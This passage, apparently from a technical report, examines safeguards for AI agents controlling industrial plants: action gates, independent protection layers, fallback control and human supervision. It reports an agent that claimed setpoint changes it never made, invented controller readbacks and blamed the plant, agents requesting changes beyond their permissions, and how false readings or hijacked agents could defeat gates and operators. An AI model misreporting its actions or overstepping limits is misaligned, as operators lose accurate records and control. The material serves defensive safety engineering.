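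Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, replaced the plant simulation with a general forecasting model. They used recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed and added 15 artificial disturbances. The forecasting model predicts the tank's level, and a language model suggests how fast and for how long to drain it. The software subtracts the proposed drainage from the forecast. For example, draining 20 mm per step for ten steps lowers the forecast level after those steps by 200 mm.

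This method kept the level below the threshold in 5 of the 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 for two other forecasting methods. It also rejected every proposal that would have raised the predicted level. However, the calculation assumes that the drain works. If the drain valve were stuck, the gate would still approve the same action and predict the same fall.

### A gate on real equipment

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents control a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber and uses commercial equipment run by a PLC. The agents had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it, a measure of that air's moisture.

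Every command went through the same software, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. It also limited the size of each step, the total change and how often changes could be made, but it didn't predict the consequences of a command. After writing a value, it read the value back from the controller.

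In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the gate, which refused 25. Fifteen of those tried to change a setpoint that was off limits, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The refusal rate partly reflects the test design, because the researchers didn't tell the agents which setpoint they could change. In 11 cases an agent tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which was sensible because the plant's guidance recommends adjusting it together with the supply air, but the agent didn't have permission to do so.

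The agents reached the target in 12 runs, and every setpoint change went through the gate. They took 15 to 21 minutes to reach the moisture target and about an hour to reach the temperature target. The temperature runs also showed a drawback of a strict limit, as one agent reached the maximum total change and kept requesting more until five refusals in a row ended the run.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than the plant's records. In at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. One agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, and it invented the controller's readback value for four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't changed, it said the plant was responsible. An operator who relied on its messages would have believed that the agent was controlling the temperature. Joo and Kim conclude that the gate's log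 should be the official record.

### Can safety rest on the gate instead of the model?

The air-handling runs are good evidence that a gate can confine an unreliable agent. The agent could misunderstand its permissions and misreport its actions without moving a setpoint beyond the fixed limits. Those limits would hold for a better or worse model too. But the runs involved one slow process with mild targets, and little was at stake if the room became slightly too warm.

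The simulations mostly measure production rather than safety. In OperAItor, a plant stop usually means that an interlock worked, so fewer stops mean more production but not necessarily fewer injuries. A gate can block a harmful command, but it can't make a poor model find the right one, so how well the plant recovers from a fault still depends on the agent. If the gate blocks a command during a fault, the plant may still be heading for a trip.

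None of these studies included an attacker, who could keep trying until a harmful command got past the gate. Gopali and colleagues call their disturbances attacks, but these disturbances only altered the recorded level. In a separate OperAItor test, an agent made proposals that deliberately broke the rules, and the ADMIT gates blocked the agent in 12 of 20 cases. The researchers chose those proposals in advance, so the result is a demonstration and doesn't show how often the gates would stop an intelligent opponent.

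A worst-case rule is more useful here than a test score. Under the tank's five-minute rule, the inflow at 3.0 m can't exceed 0.05, however cleverly a forger words a bulletin. The forger could still waste material or disturb production within that limit. The rule protects only against the danger it describes, so an agent could still damage equipment downstream with a flow that is safe for the tank.

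Predictive gates depend on their model of the plant, and the studies made very different assumptions about it.

| Plant | Equipment | Basis for the gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor and column | Simulated | Exact copy of the plant, for the digital twin and T4 |
| Distillation column | Simulated | Exact copy of the plant |
| Roll-to-roll machine | Simulated | Model with parameters wrong by 8.3 to 50% |
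| Water tank | Recorded data | Forecast plus the assumed effect of the action |
| Air-handling plant | Real | Fixed limits, with no prediction |

No study tested a predictive gate on real equipment. It is generous to assume that a digital twin matches the plant exactly, because pumps wear, pipes clog and some conditions go unmeasured. OperAItor's digital twin started from the plant's true state even when the pressure sensor was wrong, and the interlocks also used the true values, whereas a real gate would have only sensor readings.

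A gate with correct logic can still approve unsafe actions if the tank's level reading is false. If the reading freezes at 3.0 m, the filter keeps allowing an inflow of 0.05. With an outflow of 0.04, the true level reaches the trip in 25 minutes, or in five if the pump also stops. The gate should therefore get its readings directly from the plant, not from the agent, and compare them with the measured flows. The cumulative test described earlier would detect this frozen reading in a little over a minute.

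The gate can also allow for errors that such a test would miss. If the level might be 0.3 m higher than the 3 m reading, the gate should calculate with 3.3 m. The inflow limit then falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the normal flow, and the agent can't raise the inflow above that until someone confirms the level.

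## Independent protection, stopping the agent and falling back

A false level reading can mislead both the action gate and the operator, but the tank's trip still works because the safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensor and valve. A plant with an AI agent depends heavily on that separation. It also needs a way to remove the agent without creating a new hazard.

### What makes a protective layer independent

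A protective layer is independent if whatever causes the danger, or makes another layer fail, can't also make this one fail. Installing the layers as separate devices in a control cabinet doesn't guarantee this independence.

| Part of the tank's trip | Independent arrangement | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its own level sensor and connection to the tank | Sludge blocks both sensors' connections |
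| Logic | Its own controller | One PLC runs both the inflow control and the trip |
| Power | A spring closes the valve if power fails | The valve needs the plant's ordinary supply to close |
| Maintenance access | Its own engineering computer and bypass switch | One technician miscalibrates both level sensors |
| Agent's access | The agent can read the trip's status but not write to it | The agent can raise the trip point |

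A control system's backup controller doesn't provide independent protection. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains that the backup in a typical distributed control system takes over only if the system detects a fault in the main controller. The two controllers also share some hardware and software, so one undetected fault can disable both.

Engineers also have to count everything that could disable a protective layer. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the standard method for analysing these layers, give the example of a pressure relief valve in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). In several companies' studies, the relief valve itself failed 0.1 to 2 per cent of the time. The chance that someone had left a hand valve next to it closed was 1 to 4 per cent, even when the hand valve was tagged to stay open.

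An agent with no connection to the trip could still get it disabled. If the agent writes work orders, it might tell a technician to bypass the trip for a test, or to recalibrate both level sensors on the same morning. The plant should require a person to initiate any work on the SIS, and the technician should check the order with that person.

### The 2017 Triton attack

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network through the control network to the SIS, where they installed malware called Triton. The malware altered the safety controllers' software and gave the attackers complete remote control of the SIS. The US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian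 state research institute and alleges that the malware was meant to disable the SIS while making it appear to work normally.

The attack failed because bugs in the malware caused a fault that the safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the malware. If it had worked as intended, the operators might not have learned that they had no protection until they needed it.

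The FBI recommends putting safety systems on an isolated network and using a one-way gateway for any software that needs their data. The engineering computers for these systems should never connect to another network, and the controllers should stay in locked cabinets. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change the logic. A hijacked AI agent can't turn the key, so it can't change the logic unless someone has left the switch in that position. The FBI wants plants to control who holds the keys and to show operators an alarm whenever a switch is set to "program".

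### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They start with the expected frequency of a dangerous event and multiply it by the probability that each layer fails:

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{event}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

Suppose the agent issues a command that would overfill the tank once in ten years. The gate and the operator each fail to stop such a command one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate of overflow is

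$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00001 \text{ a year}$$

or once in 100,000 years. These figures are illustrative, and LOPA gives only an order of magnitude even with good data.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Now suppose that one falsified level reading accompanies each bad command and defeats both the gate and the operator. Only the trip is left:

$$0.1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

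The tank now overflows a hundred times as often, although the gate, the operator and the trip are no worse than before. Even if the shared weakness, a false reading, accompanies only one bad command in ten, the rate is about 0.00011, eleven times the original estimate.

Bridges and colleagues call independence the most important rule of LOPA. If layers depend on each other, engineers have to use a method that models the shared parts, such as a fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident. They also can't count two people from the same shift as separate layers, so a second operator in the tank's control room wouldn't add another factor of ten.

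LOPA treats failures as random, whereas an attacker can choose to send a bad command while the trip is out of service for testing. The calculation is still useful for finding shared weaknesses, but 0.00001 is not the probability of a successful attack.

### What IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits how much risk reduction a plant can claim for its ordinary control system. According to Kenexis, the limit for a protective function in that system is a factor of ten. The plant therefore cannot claim a failure rate for the gate lower than the assumed one in ten, however well the gate performs in tests, unless engineers build it to the standard for safety systems.

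The plant can also count only a limited number of protective layers that run through the control system. If a failure of that system causes the dangerous event, the plant can count one. If something else causes it, such as a pump failure, the plant can count two, provided they are separate enough. Under Kenexis's rule of thumb, the two layers may share a central processor but need their own sensors, input and output cards, and valves.

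An agent that changes the PLC's setpoint is best treated as part of the control system. The tank's gate and its 3.5 m alarm probably run through that system too, so the plant could count only one of them as independent protection. To count both, it would need an alarm with its own sensor and display.

The UK has stricter guidance for tanks. Regulators, companies and trade unions drew up *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after an overfilled petrol tank led to the Buncefield explosion in 2005. Under its simplest method, no control-system layer counts as protection if the control system caused the event. Its more permissive method still excludes an alarm that relies on the gauge that failed.

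| Assumption | Layers that count | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent | Gate, operator, trip | 0.00001 |
| Only one control-system layer counts | Gate or operator, and trip | 0.0001 |
| No control-system layer counts, or a false reading defeats both | Trip | 0.001 |
| The false reading also defeats the trip | None | 0.1 |

The first number in the calculation, one bad command in ten years, is optimistic as well. Under the UK guidance, a plant can't assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). That limit comes from IEC 61511 and applies even if the plant's own records show a lower rate. Teaching slides from Purdue University use a rate of one error a year for a person who has one opportunity a day to make it. An agent that reviews the inflow every five minutes has 288 opportunities a day.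 If it issued a bad command once a month, the figure in the first row of the table would rise from 0.00001 to 0.0012.

The trip's figure of one in a hundred needs evidence too. Bridges and colleagues warn that engineers often calculate it from the instruments and leave out human errors, such as leaving the trip bypassed after a test. A function that seems to fail less than once in 1,000 demands can turn out to fail more than once in 100 when those errors are counted.

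The gate, operator and trip together are credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10,000. According to Kenexis, when instruments and controls alone have to provide that reduction, IEC 61511 requires engineers to look again for a safer design or a safeguard without instruments, and to re-examine shared causes of failure. If they still need the full factor, they have to calculate the dependencies between layers. For the tank, an overflow pipe leading to an empty basin would be a good addition because it would work even if the instruments gave false readings.

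### Four ways to stop an agent

In its interim advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent immediately, Professional Security reports. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx adds that someone must be able to do this at two in the morning, without a meeting. In a plant, that person also has to know what will control the process once the agent has stopped.

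| Action | Effect at the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's access | The agent can't send new commands | Its last setpoint stays in force |
| Freeze the last command | The PLC holds the present inflow | The inflow may soon be wrong |
| Return to conventional control | The PLC adjusts the inflow to bring the level to 3.0 m | It needs a correct level reading |
| Shut down | The inlet closes | Production stops, and some processes become more dangerous |

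Revoking access is the right first step against a hijacked agent, but by itself it has the same effect on the tank as freezing. Suppose the level has fallen to 2.0 m after maintenance. The agent sensibly sets the inflow to 0.06 cubic metres per second while the outflow is 0.04, and plans to return the inflow to 0.04 when the level reaches 3.0 m. At 2.5 m, an operator revokes the agent's access because of a security warning.

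Once the operator removes the agent, nothing lowers the inflow, so the level keeps rising and reaches the trip after 1,000 seconds. The agent's command was safe only because the agent was going to change it later.

An action gate that keeps checking the current setpoint would prevent this. Under the five-minute rule, the gate would start reducing the inflow at 2.7 m, and the level would settle at about 3.3 m. The plant should therefore keep the gate running when it removes the agent.

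Freezing is reasonable for a short time if the process is steady. With both flows at 0.04, the tank can stay as it is while someone checks a sensor. The operator still has to watch for changes, because a frozen inflow won't respond if the outlet pump stops.

### When a sudden shutdown is dangerous

Closing the inlet makes the tank safe. A hydrocracker, the refinery unit that uses high-pressure hydrogen to break heavy oil into lighter fuels, is much harder to stop. The reaction produces heat, which speeds up the reaction. If an operator switched everything off, the flow that carries heat away would stop while the reaction continued. The reactor could overheat and release flammable hydrocarbons and hydrogen.

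According to Kenexis, protection against this hazard includes quenching the reaction through the control system and using the SIS to isolate the reactor and release its pressure. A safe shutdown is therefore a sequence of actions that needs working valves and a supply of coolant. A stop button can safely cut power to the agent's computer, but cutting power to the whole unit could cause the accident the button was meant to prevent.

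Some processes have a safe state between normal operation and shutdown. A fired heater burns gas to heat liquid flowing through tubes, and the tubes can melt and burst if the flow stops while the burner stays at full power. Putting out the flame removes the danger, but restarting requires clearing gas from the firebox and relighting the burner, which can disrupt production for a long time. Many plants first reduce the flame to a minimum and wait for the flow to return, with a full shutdown as backup. This works where the tubes can withstand the low flame long enough.

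Engineers have to define these states separately for each unit before they install an agent, because closing the inlet is safe for the tank but not for a reactor like OperAItor's.

### What should trigger a handover

CISA and its partners recommend that plants set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and write down how to bypass or replace the AI system. The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong.

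| Trigger at the tank | Response |
|---|---|
| An operator presses the stop button | Conventional level control |
| The agent sends nothing for two minutes | Conventional level control |
| The gate refuses several requests in a row | Conventional level control, and an investigation |
| The level reading disagrees with the flow meters | Match the inflow to the measured outflow and measure the level by hand |
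| The level reaches 4.32 m | Close the inlet |

The fourth row matters because conventional control can also act on a false reading. Suppose the reading freezes at 2.5 m and the conventional controller sets the inflow to 0.05. With an outflow of 0.04, the tank reaches the trip in a little over half an hour. Matching the two flows doesn't require the level reading. Even with the flow meters' combined error of 0.003, a tank at 3.0 m would take at least 80 minutes to reach the trip.

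A timeout protects the process if the agent crashes or the connection breaks. The agent has to renew its setpoint every minute, and the PLC takes over after two minutes without a renewal. In those two minutes, an inflow of 0.06 raises the level by 0.24 m if the outflow is 0.04, or by 0.72 m if the outlet pump has stopped.

The PLC must be able to take over without outside help. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control system for indoor farming that has run at more than 30 facilities over seven years. Some of these sites lost their internet connection for hours or days and kept operating normally, because all the control logic ran on local equipment and the cloud software only improved efficiency.

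Software can also decide at every step whether to hand over control. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), an AI model proposes actions for a power grid. One check predicts whether the action would overload a line, and a second simulates whether the grid's frequency would fall far enough to trigger automatic power cuts. If either check fails, a conventional controller chooses the action instead. The paper argues that the system therefore performs no worse than current industry practice, even in the worst case. That seems too strong, because the conventional controller has to start from whatever state the AI's earlier actions left the grid in. At the tank, a fallback that takes over at 4.3 m has a much harder task than one in control since 3.0 m.

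### Smooth transfer and rehearsal

A sudden change of controller can disturb a process even when both controllers are working properly. When the operator removed the agent at 2.5 m, the inflow was 0.06 cubic metres per second, but the PLC's level control might call for 0.05. The PLC can make this change gradually over a minute, which adds only 0.3 cubic metres of liquid, or 3 cm of level. In a boiler or a reactor, the same precaution can prevent a sudden change in pressure or temperature.

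The fallback controller also has to be ready to take over. Many controllers add up past errors to correct a persistent difference from the target. If such a controller keeps adding while the agent is running the process, it may make a large, unnecessary correction when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the controller follow the agent's actual output until then. Near a limit, though, a fast response matters more than a smooth handover, so the tank's inlet should close immediately when the level reaches 4.32 m.

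Control shouldn't return to the agent automatically when a fault clears. If it did, an unreliable sensor could switch the plant between the agent and the fallback every few minutes, wearing out valves and confusing the crew. A person should establish the cause and then decide whether to return control to the agent.

Plants have to rehearse all this with the people who will do it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment without it. Bridges and colleagues find that most companies test their safety instruments but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. At the tank, a useful drill would begin with a false level reading and measure how long the shift takes to notice it, remove the agent and bring the inflow under control. The plant should also run the drill at night with the smallest crew it allows.

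### Google's data-centre cooling controller

Google built one of the earliest well-documented examples of layered fallback. In 2016 it introduced an AI system that recommended ways to cool its data centres with less energy. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so Google let a new version control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new version worked.

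Every five minutes, AI software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded any action whose outcome it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI broke a safety limit, Google's system automatically switched to a neutral state, gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also end AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some possible savings.

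Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later. They give no figures for how often the system fell back to the rules or how well those transfers went.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then worked with the building-equipment company Trane to test a similar system at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent compared with Trane's rule-based controller. Each trial lasted three months, and the AI and Trane's controller ran the cooling on alternate days.

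The trials show that a fallback takes a lot of work. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and at times these conflicted so much that they ruled out every action. The AI then handed control back to the rule-based system, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Engineers also found several cases in which the rule-based system took actions that the AI's limits would have forbidden, and they relaxed some of those limits.

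Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller from their results, because the previous controller's decisions were still affecting the building. An operator who removes an agent may have to wait just as long for its effects on the plant to end. Luo and colleagues switched controllers every day, however, so their fallback was used far more often than most emergency systems are.

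In 2019 Jim Gao left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial facilities. In March 2026 the company announced a project with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre developer Applied Digital that uses AI agents for liquid cooling, according to Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*. Wider adoption has been slower than the early results suggested. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), by researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, still cites promising results mainly from simulations and lists operators' trust among the things new designs have to win.

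## What human supervision can and cannot catch

When an operator has to take over from an agent, something has usually gone wrong already, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself causes much of this difficulty. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so operators get the hardest interventions and lose the everyday work that would have prepared them.

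Two of the three ways a plant can supervise an agent are human approval and human monitoring. Under human approval, a person must accept each action before the agent carries it out. For example, if an agent asks to set a tank's inflow to 0.05 cubic metres per second, the setpoint doesn't change until the operator agrees. Under human monitoring, the agent changes the inflow by itself while the operator watches and can intervene. If the operator is distracted, a request made under approval goes unanswered and the inflow stays the same, whereas a change made under monitoring can go unnoticed and stay in effect.

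Someone can also review the agent's actions after the fact, such as an engineer who reads the week's inflow changes every Monday. This can't prevent the first accident, but it can reveal a pattern that no single action would show, such as when the agent on the simulated distillation column lowered its purity target a little at a time.

### Five conditions for safe supervision

The usual argument is that a supervising person makes an agent safe, because the person will notice a dangerous action and stop it. For that to work, the person must:

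1. see the true state of the plant
2. have enough time
3. understand what the agent is proposing or doing
4. be paying attention
5. be able to intervene effectively.

Plants commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm has a 90 per cent chance of success, the same figure as in the tank's layer-of-protection analysis. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (an IPL is an independent protection layer), Logerot (2022) asks whether plants do enough to ensure that success rate. For the response to succeed, the instrument has to work, the alarm has to sound, and the operator has to know what to do and do it correctly.

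If the five conditions were independent and equally likely to hold, each would have to hold about 98 per cent of the time to give the operator that 90 per cent chance:

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90 \qquad 0.90^5 \approx 0.59$$

If each held 90 per cent of the time, the operator would succeed in only 59 per cent of cases.

### Seeing the true state of the plant

Suppose the tank's level reading freezes at 2.5 m. The agent asks for an inflow of 0.06 to bring the level back to 3.0 m, and the operator sees 2.5 m on the screen and approves. With an outflow of 0.04, the tank reaches its trip level in 1,000 seconds, and the 3.5 m alarm stays silent. The operator's check missed the error because it relied on the same false reading as the agent's proposal.

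In a presentation on layer-of-protection analysis, the British safety regulator said it would not accept credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or who has other demands on their time (HSE, 2016).

Operators' screens can be wrong even when the sensors are accurate. According to the Greek trade site Infocom, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton reported laboratory tests in October 2026 in which AI models changed what operators' displays showed, and warned that an attacker could manipulate a process while disguising its state.

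Separate instruments are the best remedy. Bainbridge reports a suggestion to wire displays of the most important readings directly to the instruments and use software displays only for detail. For the tank, that could be a level gauge on the control-room wall with its own sensor and cable.

An operator who compares the gauge with the screen once an hour has at best a 28 per cent chance of doing so during the 1,000 seconds before the trip. The gauge therefore needs its own alarm that sounds when the two readings disagree.

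### Having enough time

When the tank fills at 0.002 m per second, the operator has 500 seconds, or about 8 minutes, between the alarm and the trip. According to The Petro Solutions, a trade site, a common industry rule of thumb is to allow control-room operators at least 30 minutes to intervene before the hazard occurs. Field operators, who work among the equipment, may get 60 minutes or more. An operator with one clear alarm and one valve to close may need only a minute, but the longer allowance provides time in case the alarm is unclear, the response is complicated or the operator is tired.

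No alarm setting above the tank's normal level could provide 30 minutes, because the level takes only 750 seconds to rise from normal to the trip. The plant would have to slow the filling instead. To leave 1,800 seconds after the 3.5 m alarm, the surplus flow could be at most

$$\frac{10 \times (4.5-3.5)}{1{,}800} \approx 0.0056 \text{ cubic metres per second}$$

With an outflow of 0.04, the inflow would have to be capped at about 0.0456 instead of 0.06. Even with that cap, the operator would have less than four minutes to respond after the alarm if the outlet pump stopped, so the plant needs an automatic response to that failure.

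*Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, attributes a disproportionate share of process safety incidents to required actions that came too late or didn't go as planned.

Operators also lose time to other alarms. In 1994 a lightning strike disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes how operators received an alarm every two or three seconds for several hours and failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled and led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. At that rate, about 200 other alarms would arrive between the tank's alarm and its trip.

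The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

Much of this alarm load is avoidable. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that a Romanian refinery cut its alarms from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000. Its engineers used Emerson software to find alarms that sounded too often or stayed on during normal operation, then assessed changes to those alarms' limits and priorities.

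These figures come from Emerson, which says the refinery now meets the guideline from the equipment users' association EEMUA. The guideline allows an operator one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or about 4,300 a month for each position staffed around the clock. If 50,000 alarms a month were spread evenly, the plant would need at least 12 such positions to meet it. Fewer alarms should help operators respond, but the figures don't measure their responses.

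AI can also warn operators earlier. Honeywell and TotalEnergies are testing a system at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas that forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, according to BIC Magazine. This is a preliminary company result based on few events, and the published figures don't include false warnings or missed events.

The tank level takes only 250 seconds to rise from normal to the alarm, so a forecast 12 minutes ahead would have to predict the change in flow itself. It is simpler to notify the operator as soon as the agent raises the inflow, which gives the operator 750 seconds before the trip.

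### Understanding what the agent proposes

Approval requests often describe an action in a form people can't evaluate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents that work with computer files. In 31 of them, the user saw a command but not its effect on the files. A short command can look routine but run a long script that does something harmful.

An operator can judge a request more easily if it states the action's expected effect. For example, "Raise the inflow to 0.06, which will fill the tank to its trip level in 750 seconds at the present outflow" is more useful than "Write 0.06 to the inlet controller." As with the approval gateway described earlier, conventional software should write this description, not the agent.

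People tend to believe an agent's own account of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. The agent's log listed three items as added to a pizza order, and one participant accepted this although the basket contained only two. In later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

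Even a perfect description wouldn't be enough for a person to check some agents' decisions. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

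This matters little at the tank, where the operator can work out the effect of an inflow with a pocket calculator, but much more at a plant like Fadhili, where several learned controllers adjust a complex process together.

### Paying attention

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms have to watch for rare faults. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A reliable agent makes monitoring even harder, since an operator may go months without seeing a mistake.

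Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on an automated system instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it. The tank's operator would make this error if they overlooked a rising level because the agent raised no concern. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. The operator would make this error if they approved the inflow the agent recommended even though the screen showed it was too high.

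A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests in a row stop looking closely at them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Several experiments have measured how often people catch errors in these conditions. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers used the company's coding agent, and partway through each session a research company replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions.

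In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose between two manoeuvres with the help of an automated adviser that was sometimes wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

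| Study | Participants | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in code | 39% |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results* | 56 people | Wrong advice on a manoeuvre | 43% |
| Yan | One of three groups, 113 people in all | Actions outside the user's request | About 60% |

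The tasks are too different to rank the results, but all four are far below the 90 per cent that plants assume for an operator. People used some judgement about the automated adviser's advice, accepting it 75 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong.

Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect. A supervisor who feels sure may also have stopped checking too early.

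Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a plant supervisor's knowledge of the process matters more than their experience with agents.

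Supervision can be useful even when it misses a lot. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. An operator who closely watches one tank's agent could similarly miss a problem with the next tank.

### How supervision changes with experience

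Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it only about 5 per cent.

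An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and it didn't get worse during a session. Anthropic used this result to justify making the check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Even so, the gap is large enough to support checking actions automatically before a person sees them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5 to 9 per cent.

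Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many dangerous actions users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents with computer files, although the risk can't be calculated without knowing how many sessions went well.

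How people supervise software agents is an imperfect guide to how operators would supervise agents in a control room. A programmer can pause the agent, run a test and often restore an earlier version. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in its data were irreversible. In a plant, a tank keeps filling while the operator thinks. But plant operators may well be more careful than paid testers, because they have formal training, written procedures and colleagues on the same shift, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone.

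A coding agent may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session, while the tank's agent might ask a few times in a shift. Having fewer requests to review should reduce approval fatigue, but it makes boredom more likely. Despite its results for the automated check, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer infrastructure.

### Intervening effectively

An operator who notices a problem in time still needs the skill to fix it. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. She argues that unused skills fade, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. This is a reasonable inference, but the studies compared operators with different levels of experience and did not measure how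 quickly unused skills fade.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The tank's operator has 500 seconds, which may be enough time to close the inlet but probably not to work out why the level is rising or whether closing the inlet will cause trouble elsewhere.

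Automation can hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose the outlet pump is wearing out and its flow slowly falls. The agent lowers the inflow to match, so the level stays at 3.0 m and the operator sees nothing unusual. The operator learns of the problem only when the pump stops, after weeks of wear. An alarm for unusual changes in the inflow would have revealed the wear earlier.

Operators still need skill when they have a stop button, because revoking the agent's access can leave the inflow at 0.06 with nobody planning to reduce it, as in the earlier example. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. She argues that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

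### What improves supervision

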